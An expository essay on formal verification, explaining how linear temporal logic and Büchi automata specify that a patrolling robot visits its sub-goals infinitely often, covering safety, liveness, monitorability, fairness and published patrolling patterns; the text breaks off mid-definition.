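# Specifying and verifying that an agent visits its sub-goals infinitely often

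## Tasks without an end, and the language for describing them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. In the classical case, the system is a program that takes an input, computes and stops, and the specification describes the correct output. Many other systems, such as operating systems and patrolling robots, are useful only while they keep running, and have no final output to check. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that earlier work on program correctness had ignored such systems, for which halting is abnormal. Their users want certain things to happen repeatedly, so a typical requirement is that the system visit each of several sub-goals infinitely often.

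The example throughout is a robot that patrols a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5 clockwise. It starts in cell 0 and moves one cell clockwise at every step. Sub-goal A is in cell 0, B is in cell 2 and C is in cell 4. A second robot moves the same way except in cell 3, where a fault means it may either move on to cell 4 or stay where it is, with no limit on how often it stays.

### Runs and traces

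A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, which for the robot is just the number of its cell. A step leads from a state to one of its possible successors. The subject needs little more modelling than this. Pnueli defined a system as a set of states, a relation between states and their possible successors, and an initial state, and mentioned robot-driving programs as one example.

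A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in the initial state and follows the steps. The working robot has exactly one run, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, 1 and so on. The faulty robot has infinitely many, because it can wait a different number of times in each round. In one of these runs, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, …, it stays in state 3 forever. A system that stops can also be given infinite runs by repeating its final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider (1985) do in *Defining Liveness*.

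Most requirements concern only part of the state. The label of a state is the set of relevant facts that are true in it, here the sub-goals in the robot's cell. The trace of a run is the sequence of its states' labels. The working robot's trace is {A}, ∅, {B}, ∅, {C}, ∅, {A}, …, where ∅ is the empty label. The trace doesn't distinguish between cells 1, 3 and 5, because they all have the same label.

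A property is the set of infinite sequences that are acceptable. A system satisfies a property if all its runs belong to that set. If the property is about labels, the same condition applies to the system's traces. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues state the verification problem this way in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, where they ask whether the system's set of traces is contained in the set the specification allows.

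A system satisfies a requirement only if all its runs do, so it can fail both a requirement and its opposite. A single run either reaches C at some time or never does, but the faulty robot satisfies neither "it reaches C" nor "it never reaches C". The run that waits for ever in cell 3 violates the first, and the run that never waits violates the second. Failing to prove a requirement therefore does not prove its opposite.

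### Five operators for talking about time

A requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formula that combines labels with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") and a few operators that refer to later positions in the run. A formula is true or false at each position, and a run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position.

| Formula | True at position i when | Example from the ring | Working robot | Faulty robot |
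|---|---|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at position i + 1 | X X B: two steps from now the robot is at B | satisfies | satisfies |
| F p (eventually) | p is true at i or at some later position | F C: the robot reaches C | satisfies | fails |
| G p (always) | p is true at i and at every later position | G(B → X X C): two steps after any visit to B the robot is at C | satisfies | fails |
| p U q (until) | q is true at some position j, at or after i, and p is true at every position from i up to but not including j | X(¬A U C): after the first step the robot keeps off A until it reaches C, and it does reach C | satisfies | fails |
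| p W q (weak until) | p U q is true, or p is true at i and at every later position | X(¬A W C): after the first step the robot keeps off A unless it has reached C | satisfies | satisfies |

The last two examples have an X in front because the robot starts on A. They differ only on runs in which C never occurs. A robot that stays in cell 3 forever avoids A forever, which satisfies the formula with W but not the one with U.

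Pnueli's 1977 system had only F and G, which he adapted from a logic of tenses that philosophers had studied. The usual presentation today starts from X and U and defines the other operators from them. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026), for instance, uses F p as an abbreviation for "true U p", and G p is equivalent to ¬F¬p, which means that p is never false in the future. The future includes the present, so both robots satisfy F A before they move.

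A single visit to C satisfies F C, so a robot that reached C once and then broke down would satisfy it. A patrol must visit C infinitely often, which requires nesting the operators as GF C. This means that at every position, C occurs at that position or later.

### Safety and liveness

The faulty robot fails both G(B → X X C) and F C because of the same cell, but an observer can detect only the first failure after finitely many steps. Suppose the robot has gone 0, 1, 2, 3, 3. It was at B and two steps later it was not at C, so the G formula is false whatever the robot does next. F C is still open, and it stays open through any finite wait because a visit to C could still follow. It is false only if the robot waits forever.

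Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named the two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces the pair to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on ordinary programs. Floyd proved that a program gives no wrong answer if it stops, and separately that it stops. Few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to stop, so both notions had to be generalized. The names came from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they have other meanings. Lamport defined safety precisely in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985.

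The definitions of Alpern and Schneider are short. Let P be a property.

- P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some infinite continuation that puts the whole in P.

A property is a safety property if every violation has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be continued in a way that satisfies it. G(B → X X C) is a safety property, and F C is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns F C into a safety property. For example, "the robot reaches C within ten steps" is a safety property because, after ten steps without C, nothing the robot does later can satisfy it.

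A "continuation" can be any sequence of states, including one that the system at hand could never produce. F C is therefore a liveness property even if the robot is bolted to the floor of cell 3 and will never reach C, since the classification depends only on the requirement. Lamport (2025) makes this point in a footnote in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*.

That book also defines safety slightly differently. It counts a requirement as a property only if repeating a state never changes whether a sequence meets it, and it evaluates a finite sequence by repeating the last state forever. "The robot changes cell at every step" is therefore not a property in the book's sense, though Alpern and Schneider thought a requirement of this sort should count as safety. Alpern and Schneider's definition is more convenient for the ring, because a repeated state is what distinguishes the two robots.

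A finite observation can settle some liveness properties. Amjad and colleagues use three verdicts on a finite beginning: definitely true, definitely false and undecided. For F C, the verdict becomes "true" at the first visit to C and can never be "false". For G(B → X X C), it can become "false" but never "true". The patrol's formula, GF C, stays undecided whatever the robot has done so far. Alpern and Schneider's remark explains why: the "bad thing" that a safety property rules out happens at an identifiable moment, while the "good thing" that a liveness property requires may be an infinite collection of events.

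The paper that proposed this definition of liveness concedes that there is little hope of proving it correct, but argues that no definition could be more permissive. If some finite beginning were irreparable, that would itself be a bad thing, and ruling out bad things is the job of safety. The paper also considers stricter definitions. One requires that any acceptable run remain acceptable when any finite beginning is put in front of it. F C meets this condition, but G(A → F C), "every visit to A leads to a visit to C", does not. A run that visits neither A nor C satisfies G(A → F C), but the same run with a single visit to A put in front does not. Since "every request gets an answer" has the same form, the stricter definition would exclude one of the standard examples of liveness.

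Gordon Plotkin, whose topological description of the two classes they used, was unhappy with the result for another reason. The conjunction of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, "from some point on the robot stays in cell 0" and "from some point on the robot stays in cell 1" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Anyone who writes a list of liveness requirements therefore has to check separately that they are compatible.

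Liveness requirements are useful in practice, even though only an infinite run can violate them and nobody will ever watch one. Lamport grants that liveness is useless in theory, since a proof that a program eventually finishes doesn't rule out its taking a billion years. But such a proof is usually easier than a proof of a time limit, a program that never finishes misses every time limit, and working out why a program must finish gives a good idea of how long it will take. Liveness checks also catch simple mistakes in specifications that safety checks can miss, since a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

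### Every property splits into the two

Many requirements, such as X(¬A U C) from the table, are neither safety nor liveness properties. After the sequence 0, 1, 0, the robot has returned to A without reaching C, and no continuation can satisfy the formula, so it is not a liveness property. Waiting forever in cell 3 also violates the formula, but every finite prefix of that wait can be continued in a way that satisfies it, so it is not a safety property either. The only property in both classes is the trivial one that accepts every sequence.

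Alpern and Schneider proved that these requirements, like all others, split into a safety half and a liveness half whose conjunction is the original. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Given a property P, let S be the set of all infinite sequences whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. S is a safety property, and it contains P along with the sequences that violate P even though each of their finite beginnings could still be continued to satisfy it. Let L contain everything in P and everything outside S. Both S and L contain P, and any sequence in both must lie in P, so their conjunction is P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If the sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. Amjad and colleagues have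 since proved the theorem by a different route and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

For "a until b" the split is the one that the operators suggest. As Giacobbe and colleagues write it,

a U b = (a W b) ∧ F b.

The first half is a pure safety property, which requires a to hold at every step before b first holds. The second is a pure liveness property, which requires b to hold eventually. With ¬A for a and C for b, evaluated from the first step, both robots satisfy the safety half, but the faulty robot fails the liveness half.

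The split is not unique. For a U b, the recipe in the proof gives the same safety half, a W b, but a weaker liveness half, F(¬a ∨ b), which excludes only the runs in which a stays true forever and b never becomes true. On the ring, this liveness half requires the robot to reach A or C at some time after the start. It leaves less to prove and is still enough, because the safety half prevents the robot from reaching A before C.

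The theorem alone does not show that the split into safety and liveness is useful. Alpern and Schneider showed in the same paper that, when there are at least two states, every property P is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. One consists of P and all sequences that end in cell 0 for ever, and the other of P and all sequences that end in cell 1 for ever. Both are liveness properties, because any finite beginning can continue with only 0s or only 1s, and they have only P in common. The split into safety and liveness is more useful than this one because its two halves call for different proofs, as Lamport had already observed in 1977. A safety proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs some measure of progress that cannot go on falling for ever.

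The working robot clearly visits A, B and C forever, but it is less clear what would count as a proof. A log of a million perfect rounds is not enough, because it is finite and could be followed by staying in cell 3 forever. Showing that the robot never leaves the ring or skips a cell is not enough either, because the same is true of the faulty robot. The natural argument is that the working robot has only one possible run, which returns to its starting point. But this relies on the robot having no choices and only six states, so it doesn't help with a robot that picks its own route, moves at random or has infinitely many possible positions. A more general proof would need a finite set of checks on states and steps that establishes that every infinite run keeps returning to all three sub-goals, and that fails for the robot that can wait in cell 3.

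## What "infinitely often" demands

The patrol has to keep returning to A, B and C, and the requirement for each sub-goal has the same form. A run satisfies recurrence for p, written GF p, if for every time i there is a time j ≥ i at which p holds. If a visit is a time at which p holds, this is equivalent to having infinitely many visits. With only finitely many, some time i would come after all of them and have no j, whereas infinitely many visits cannot all come before a given i. The definition doesn't limit how long after i the next visit may come, and past visits don't remove the need for later ones.

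### No finite beginning settles it

No finite beginning of a run determines whether the run satisfies GF p, however long it is and however many visits it contains. Any beginning can be continued so that p holds at every later time, which satisfies GF p, or at no later time, which violates it. For example, a robot that has stood in cell 3 for a million steps may still start patrolling again.

A single visit confirms F p, and a single step where p is false refutes G p. No finite run can confirm or refute GF p, because another visit must follow each one, and a visit can still come after any finite wait.

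Some monitors and planners rewrite a formula after each state into the requirement that remains for the rest of the run. For F C (the robot eventually reaches C), the remainder is F C until the robot reaches C, and "true" afterwards. For GF C (the robot visits C infinitely often), the remainder is always GF C. The formula is equivalent to F C ∧ X GF C, where X means "from the next state on", so after one step the remainder is GF C if the robot was at C and F C ∧ GF C if it was not. GF C implies F C, so the second remainder also simplifies to GF C.

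*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to follow LTL instructions. The remaining formula alone could not distinguish good runs from bad ones, so the method also tracks a second formula, which is F C for the patrol. When the agent visits C, the second formula becomes true, and the automaton that tracks the task emits a signal and restarts that formula. A run satisfies GF C exactly when it produces infinitely many signals, so no finite number of signals can settle whether it does.

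### What a test or a monitor can report

A finite test can therefore neither confirm nor refute GF C. In practice, testers set a time-out and count, say, an hour without a visit as a failure, but then they are testing a different requirement, one with a deadline.

Run-time monitors have the same difficulty. A monitor is a program that reads the states of a running system and reports a verdict once those states settle whether a property holds. There are competing definitions of a "monitorable" property, and Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) developed a logic in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* partly to compare them. Amjad and colleagues arranged several of the definitions in a hierarchy. They call a finite beginning good if its verdict is "definitely true", bad if it is "definitely false", and ugly if no finite extension of it gets either verdict. One strict definition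 counts a property as monitorable only if it has no ugly beginnings. The weakest requires just one beginning that is good or bad. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes a similar condition, a verdict on at least some finite execution, as arguably the minimum that makes monitoring worthwhile. GF p is not monitorable under any of these definitions, because every beginning is ugly, including the empty one.

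Some properties meet the weak definition of monitorability but not the strict one. An example in the style of Amjad and colleagues is GF C ∨ X B, "the robot visits C infinitely often, or it is at B after one step". If the robot is at B after one step, the formula is permanently satisfied. If it is anywhere else, the monitor will never report anything. The formula GF C ∨ X ¬B is also weakly monitorable, but the conjunction of the two is equivalent to GF C, so a requirement can be unmonitorable even when each of its parts is weakly monitorable.

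Even a monitor that can revise its verdict cannot settle on the right answer for every run. Suppose one could, announcing "yes" or "no" after every state. We give it states without p until it announces "no", which it must eventually do because a run that continued this way forever would violate GF p. Then we give it one state with p, followed by more states without p until it announces "no" again. Repeating this produces a run with infinitely many visits, on which the monitor announces "no" infinitely often and so never settles on "yes".

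These arguments assume that any continuation is possible, but someone who knows the system can rule many out. Before the working robot moves, we already know it will satisfy GF C, because its only possible run does. A third robot has a motor that can burn out in cell 3, which puts it in an extra state it can never leave. Once it is seen in that state, we know it has violated GF C. Knowing the system doesn't help with the earlier faulty robot, because from every cell it can either patrol forever or go to cell 3 and stay there.

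Dederichs and Weber introduced a notion that fits these cases, liveness with respect to a safety property, which Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991) took up in *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View*. If the safety property is "the system allows every step", then GF C is live with respect to it when the system can extend every finite beginning it can produce into a run that satisfies GF C. The faulty robot meets this condition, but the one that can burn out does not. A designer who has a certificate for the system can monitor the certificate's conditions instead of the property.

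### Eventually, from some point on, and within T steps

"Infinitely often" is easy to confuse with three other requirements. The weakest is F C, which a single visit satisfies.

Persistence, written FG p, requires a time i such that p holds at every time j ≥ i. A robot that parks at C forever satisfies both FG C and GF C, but it never returns to A or B. The working robot satisfies GF C but violates FG C, because it keeps returning to sub-goals in other cells. The negation of recurrence is a persistence property, since ¬GF p is equivalent to FG ¬p. A run that does not visit C infinitely often therefore avoids C from some time on. No finite observation can determine whether persistence holds either, because FG p is the negation of GF ¬p.

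Bounded return fixes a number T and requires a visit among any T consecutive times. The first visit then comes by time T − 1, and each later one follows the last within T steps. In LTL this is

G(p ∨ X p ∨ XX p ∨ … ∨ X…X p),

where the last term has T − 1 copies of X. The working robot satisfies bounded return to C with T = 6. It fails with T = 5, because it passes through cells 5, 0, 1, 2 and 3 without being at C.

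Bounded return is a safety property because any run that violates it contains T consecutive times without a visit, and no continuation can repair the run after that. A monitor needs only a counter that increases by one at each state without p, resets to 0 at each visit, and triggers an alarm when it reaches T. A controller can keep the same counter and act before it reaches T.

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, observed that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unknown k, and that a liveness guarantee is often unacceptable without a bound on the wait. LTL has no operator for this, so they added one, "prompt eventually". A system satisfies a formula of the extended logic if a single k works for all its runs. Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, let the bound differ from run to run. For example, a robot might pick a number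 N before it starts and then wait N extra steps in cell 3 in every round. Each of its runs returns to C within N + 6 steps, but no single bound covers all the runs.

A bound helps with monitoring only if the specification gives a particular value of T, which makes the requirement a safety property. If it requires only that some T exists, no finite observation can settle whether the run satisfies it, and the same is true of GF p. Any finite beginning can continue with a visit at every step, so that some bound holds for the run, or with no further visits, so that none does.

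A requirement without numbers also has advantages. *Finitary winning in omega-regular games* notes that the unbounded form is simple and does not depend on how finely the model divides time. If an engineer refines each move of the robot into ten motor steps, the bound of 6 becomes 60, while GF C stays the same.

### Where these requirements stand in a hierarchy

F C and GF C are both liveness properties, although F C requires only one visit to C and GF C requires infinitely many. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, proposed a finer classification than safety and liveness. It uses a set Φ of finite sequences, such as those that end at C, and classifies a property by how many of a run's finite prefixes must belong to Φ. The table shows the four possible requirements, which define four basic classes, and logical combinations of these give two more. The last two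 columns refer to the example in each row.

| Class | Condition on a run's beginnings | Example on the ring | Can a finite beginning confirm it? | Can one refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all are in Φ | any six consecutive times include a visit to C | no | yes |
| Guarantee | at least one is in Φ | F C | yes | no |
| Obligation | combination of safety and guarantee | F C ∧ G(B → X X C) | no | yes |
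| Recurrence | infinitely many are in Φ | GF C | no | no |
| Persistence | all but finitely many are in Φ | FG C | no | no |
| Reactivity | combination of recurrence and persistence | GF A → GF C | no | no |

The higher classes contain the lower ones. For example, G p is also a recurrence property in this sense, because if Φ is the set of sequences in which p holds throughout, infinitely many beginnings of a run belong to Φ only if all of them do. Obligation contains both safety and guarantee properties and is exactly the overlap of recurrence and persistence. Reactivity contains all the other classes. Every LTL property is a reactivity property, and *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) identifies reactivity with the ω-regular properties, those that finite automata on infinite sequences can express.

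GF p does not belong to any class below recurrence. Manna and Pnueli state that no finite combination of safety and guarantee formulas expresses it, which is consistent with the failure of the monitor that could revise its verdict. They also show that a conjunction of recurrence properties is also a recurrence property, so the whole patrol belongs to the same class as each of its sub-goals.

Less obviously, "every request gets an answer" belongs there too. The formula G(A → F C) holds exactly when there are infinitely many times at which every visit to A so far has been answered by a visit to C. A run that never visits A satisfies this trivially, but a run that visits A and never reaches C afterwards fails because that request stays unanswered.

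### A system whose gaps grow

Recurrence without bounded return does not require a fault or any choice. Consider a system whose state is a pair of whole numbers (k, r). While r is above 0, each step lowers r by one. At r = 0 the system is at its goal, and the next step raises k by one and sets r to the new k. Starting from (1, 1), the run is

(1, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0), (3, 3), (3, 2), (3, 1), (3, 0), (4, 4), …

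with visits at times 1, 4, 8, 13, 19 and so on. From any state (k, r) the next visit is exactly r steps away, so a visit always follows and the run satisfies GF goal.

However, no fixed T works. Before its k-th visit, the system passes through k non-goal states in a row, (k, k) down to (k, 1), so the stretch before the T-th visit already breaks the bound T. The k-th visit comes at time k(k + 3)/2 − 1. With T = 100, a monitor would raise no alarm through the 99th visit, at time 5,048. It would then raise one at time 5,148, after 100 steps without a visit and one step before the system reaches the goal again.

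Visits also become rare. By time 1,000,000 the system has made 1,412 visits, about one in every 708 steps, and the proportion of time at the goal tends to zero. GF p allows this, so anyone who cares about the frequency of visits has to require it separately.

The same run shows why LTL cannot express "some bound exists". A lasso is a finite path followed by a loop that repeats forever. If a lasso visits p infinitely often, it visits p at least once in the loop, so the gaps between visits are bounded. "Some bound exists" and GF p therefore agree on every lasso. Two LTL formulas that agree on every lasso agree on all runs, so an LTL formula for "some bound exists" would be equivalent to GF p. But the growing-gap run satisfies GF p, and its gaps have no bound. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) makes the more general point that such objectives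 are not ω-regular.

### Why a finite system cannot do this

The growing-gap system needs infinitely many states, since k rises without limit. If a system instead has finitely many reachable states, n of which are not goal states, and all its runs satisfy GF goal, then no run goes more than n consecutive times without a visit.

To prove this, suppose some run passes through n + 1 non-goal states in a row. There are only n non-goal states, so some state s occurs twice in this stretch. The part of the run between the two occurrences is a loop that contains no goal state. The possible next steps depend only on the current state, so the system can also follow the run to s and then repeat this loop forever. That run never visits a goal state after reaching s, which contradicts the assumption that all runs satisfy GF goal.

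If every run of a finite system satisfies recurrence, the system therefore satisfies bounded return with T = n + 1. The working robot passes through all five cells other than C between visits to C, so the bound is exact. *Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (2013) cites the corresponding result for games on finite graphs, where the bounded and unbounded versions of "infinitely often" coincide. The two versions already differ for pushdown systems, which add an unlimited stack to a finite control, because the height of the stack can serve as k.

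The theorem assumes that all runs satisfy GF C, and this is necessary. The faulty robot has only six states, but one of its runs waits once in cell 3 in the first round, twice in the second, three times in the third, and so on. This run satisfies GF C, but its waits have no bound. It does not contradict the theorem, because the robot also has a run that waits in cell 3 forever and so violates GF C.

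The bound may also be of little practical use. A controller with forty on–off variables can have 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand steps per second, the theorem would allow roughly 35 years between visits. If a deadline matters, it has to be part of the specification.

### When "infinitely often" is an assumption

Recurrence can also be an assumption about a system's surroundings. The faulty robot violates GF C only on runs in which it eventually stays in cell 3 forever, although the step to cell 4 remains possible. If an engineer is confident that the fault always clears, these runs occur only in the model, and a fairness assumption excludes them. Manna and Pnueli express the two standard kinds of fairness in terms of when a step is possible and when the system takes it.

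- Weak fairness means that the step does not remain possible from some point on without the system ever taking it. As a formula this is GF(¬possible ∨ taken), which is a recurrence property.
- Strong fairness means that if the step is possible infinitely often, the system takes it infinitely often. This is GF possible → GF taken, which is a reactivity property.

Weak fairness is enough for the faulty robot, but not if a door between cells 3 and 4 is open only at even times. A robot that stays in cell 3 forever then satisfies weak fairness, because the step to cell 4 is impossible at every odd time. It violates strong fairness, because the step is possible at every even time and the robot never takes it.

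*A Type System for Communication-Safe Hardware Design* (Jha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses assumptions of this kind. It attaches progress markers to the components of a chip design. In its example, the clock must tick infinitely often in every infinite execution, and each marker must appear infinitely often in every fair infinite execution.

Fairness does not restore the bound for finite systems. The proof of that bound constructs a run that repeats a loop forever, and fairness may exclude such a run. Under weak fairness, all the remaining runs of the faulty robot visit C infinitely often, including the one whose waits grow by one each round. Alur and Henzinger argue that the standard definition of fairness is often weaker than it needs to be, and propose that every run should have some k such that no possible step has to wait more than k consecutive times. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness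 in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) also assumes bounded fairness when it seeks to guarantee bounded waiting, because otherwise a scheduler could delay a process for longer and longer.

A different problem arises when the agent can influence whether the assumption holds. Suppose that someone else operates the door. No robot can pass a closed door, so a reasonable specification is

GF open → GF C,

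A robot that can hold the door shut can satisfy the specification "if the door opens infinitely often, the robot visits C infinitely often" without visiting C again. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so the robot can stand still and hold the door shut forever.

Software that constructs controllers from such specifications does find solutions like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of two rows and three columns in which the rows connect only in the middle. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, on the assumption that a second robot, which can get in its way, visits the other two corners infinitely often. The existing tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move to the upper row, then enters the lower left corner and stays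 there. The second robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the implication is true, even though neither robot visits both of its corners infinitely often.

If the robot has full control of the door, opening it is part of the robot's task, and the specification should be GF open ∧ GF C. Where control is shared, Majumdar and colleagues add a condition called non-conflictingness. After every finite prefix of play that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils the assumption. Parking in the other robot's corner violates this condition. With the condition added, their algorithm produced a strategy in which the two robots take turns in the middle. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows no faster with the size of the game than that of the usual method.

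Non-conflictingness cannot be added to the specification as an LTL formula. If every run in a set satisfies an LTL formula, so does every run in any subset. But removing runs can destroy non-conflictingness, because the removed runs may be the only ones in which the second robot gets back to its corner. A verifier has to check the condition on the graph of states, by confirming that the second robot's goals are reachable from every state the strategy can reach.

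## Stating a repeated round of sub-goals with formulas and Büchi automata

The patrol combines three recurrence requirements:

GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C.

This formula leaves the order open. The working robot visits A, B and C in turn. A robot that goes round anticlockwise, through cells 0, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, visits A, then C, then B, and it satisfies the formula too. Someone who wants the clockwise order might nest the operators instead:

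GF(A ∧ F(B ∧ F C)).

This formula means that, again and again, the robot visits A, later B, and later still C. It is equivalent to the plain patrol formula, although it looks stronger.

### Why nesting does not fix the order

Suppose a run satisfies the nested formula, and take any time i. The run visits A at some time j ≥ i, B at some k ≥ j and C at some l ≥ k, all at or after i. Since i was arbitrary, the run visits each sub-goal infinitely often and so satisfies the plain patrol.

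Now suppose a run satisfies the plain patrol, and again take any time i. Because A, B and C all recur, the run visits A at some j ≥ i, B at some k ≥ j, and C at some l ≥ k. So A ∧ F(B ∧ F C) is true at j. Such a j exists for every i, as the nested formula requires.

The anticlockwise robot, for example, is at A at time 0, B at time 4 and C at time 8. It also passes C at time 2 and A at time 6, which the formula allows. The proof works for any number of sub-goals in any order, so GF(C ∧ F(B ∧ F A)) also specifies the same patrol.

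Nesting matters when each place needs only one visit. A run that visits C, B and A once each, in that order, satisfies F A ∧ F B ∧ F C but not F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F C)). However, the nested formula still allows a robot to visit a later place early. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, where a robot must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, the kitchen and the office again satisfies this formula. To rule that out, they add the clause ¬office U kitchen.

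A time limit can also make the nested form rule out some patrols in the wrong order. *MightyPPL* (2025), which describes a verification tool for a timed temporal logic, includes a patrol in which the robot must visit the locations in order within every window of m time units. If each step takes one unit and the window runs from the present to m steps ahead, the clockwise robot needs m = 9, because just after leaving A it must return to A and then visit B and C. The anticlockwise robot needs m = 13. With m from 9 to 12, the formula therefore accepts the clockwise robot and rejects the anticlockwise one, but only because the wrong direction takes longer.

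### Order as a safety requirement

To enforce the order directly, a specification has to forbid visiting a sub-goal too early. The clauses that forbid this are safety properties, because an early visit happens at a definite step.

If A were true at every step the robot spends in cell 0, a robot that stopped there to take a reading would produce two As in a row, which would violate a rule against visiting A twice. In the formulas below, A, B and C are therefore true only at the step when the robot arrives in the corresponding cell, and the start in cell 0 counts as an arrival. The state must then also record whether the robot has just moved. The plain patrol means the same under both definitions, because a robot cannot keep visiting three different cells without repeatedly arriving in each of them. The traces of the working and faulty robots do not change either, since neither robot stops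 on a sub-goal.

Four clauses fix the order on the ring:

- (¬B ∧ ¬C) W A
- G(A → X((¬A ∧ ¬C) W B))
- G(B → X((¬A ∧ ¬B) W C))
- G(C → X((¬B ∧ ¬C) W A))

The robot must arrive at A before it arrives at B or C. After A, the next sub-goal it arrives at must be B, after B it must be C, and after C it must be A again.

All four clauses use the weak until, which allows the robot never to reach the next sub-goal. A robot that never moves satisfies them all, so the specification also needs a liveness condition. Adding GF A is enough, because the order clauses let the robot return to A only after visiting B and then C. If it visits A infinitely often, it must also visit B and C infinitely often.

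The two halves catch different faults. The anticlockwise robot satisfies GF A but breaks an order clause at time 2, when it arrives at C although B is due. The faulty robot never breaks an order clause, but it violates GF A on runs where it eventually stays in cell 3 forever.

A looser version lets the robot return to a sub-goal before moving on to the next, so that A, A, B, C is an acceptable round. It keeps the first clause and weakens the others to G(A → X(¬C W B)), G(B → X(¬A W C)) and G(C → X(¬B W A)). GF A is then too weak for the liveness half, because a robot could keep returning to A and never reach B, so the full patrol formula GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C is needed.

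### A chain of responses that never starts

Another natural attempt is "A is followed by B, B by C, and C by A":

G(A → F B) ∧ G(B → F C) ∧ G(C → F A).

A robot that starts in cell 5 with a flat battery satisfies this formula, because it never visits A, B or C and each implication holds trivially. The mistake doesn't show in the ring because its robots start at A, which triggers the chain of implications immediately. The formula gives the wrong answer when the same robot starts in a different cell.

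Adding F(A ∨ B ∨ C) repairs the chain by requiring at least one visit to some sub-goal. That visit leads to a visit to the next sub-goal, and so on forever. The repaired formula is equivalent to the plain patrol, so it does not enforce the order either.

The repair works only if the sub-goals are in places that do not overlap. According to the pattern catalogue's web pages at TU Wien, a robot may be in two locations at once, such as a room and the area that contains it. If A, B and C can all be true at once, a single such moment satisfies the whole chain, because "eventually" includes the present, and the robot need never visit any of them again. GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C is shorter and is correct whether or not the places overlap.

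### The patrolling patterns in a published catalogue

Menghi and colleagues compiled their catalogue because of mistakes like these. They collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and distilled them into 22 patterns, each with a ready-made formula. The patterns could express 1,154 of the 1,251 existing specifications they tried.

The table gives the four patrolling patterns that concern order, for three locations. A, B and C are the catalogue's first three locations, and D is a fourth with no sub-goal. The part in brackets before ω repeats forever.

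| Pattern | Formula | Trace listed as correct | Trace listed as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolling | GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C | A D C A D B (B C A)ω | A B C (A C)ω |
| Sequenced patrolling | GF(A ∧ F(B ∧ F C)) | A D C A D B (A B C)ω | A D C A D B (A C)ω |
| Ordered patrolling | the sequenced formula, with ¬B U A, ¬C U B, G(B → X(¬B U A)), G(C → X(¬C U B)) and G(A → X(¬A U C)) | A A B D D C (A B C)ω | A D C A D B (A B C)ω |
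| Strict ordered patrolling | the ordered formula, with G(A → X(¬A U B)) and G(B → X(¬B U C)) | A D B D C (A B C)ω | A D A B D C (A B C)ω |

The proof above shows that sequenced patrolling adds no requirement to plain patrolling, although TU Wien describes it as a specialisation that requires visits in sequence. The sample traces do not show this, because the one listed as a violation visits B only once and so violates plain patrolling too. The trace (A C B)ω should distinguish the two patterns, but it satisfies both formulas. The catalogue's patterns for single visits do differ, since its example of a faulty sequenced visit goes to all three locations, but never to C after B.

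The ordered formula has the opposite problem, since it is stricter than its description. The catalogue lists A A B D D C (A B C)ω as correct, but the second step of this trace violates the clause G(A → X(¬A U C)), which forbids a second A before C. As printed, the ordered formula allows only the cycle A, B, C with no repeats. After A, the robot may not return to A before C, and it may not visit C before B, so B comes next. By the same reasoning, C follows B and A follows C. The ordered and strict patterns therefore coincide, and the catalogue's detailed entry for the strict pattern gives the ordered formula as its template.

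Deleting the clause G(A → X(¬A U C)) makes the formula accept the sample trace, but the formula then also accepts traces it should reject. Consider a robot that goes from A to B, turns round, and patrols anticlockwise forever, visiting A, B, A, C, B, A, C, B and so on. There is an A between any two Bs and a B between any two Cs, so the robot satisfies all the remaining clauses, even though it goes the wrong way from its third visit on. The looser clauses given earlier, with G(A → X(¬C W B)) and its two companions, accept the sample trace and reject this robot's trace.

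To allow pauses under the strict pattern without labelling arrivals, Menghi and colleagues offer a variation in which a clause takes effect only when the robot leaves a location. For two locations, the condition "A" becomes "A now and not A at the next step", so the robot can stay at A for several steps without breaking the rule.

### Büchi automata

A formula states the requirement compactly, but most proof methods need something that can follow a run step by step. For traces that never end, the usual choice is a Büchi automaton, which Julius Richard Büchi introduced in the 1960s. The definition below follows Kupferman, in *Automata Theory and Model Checking*. An automaton consists of

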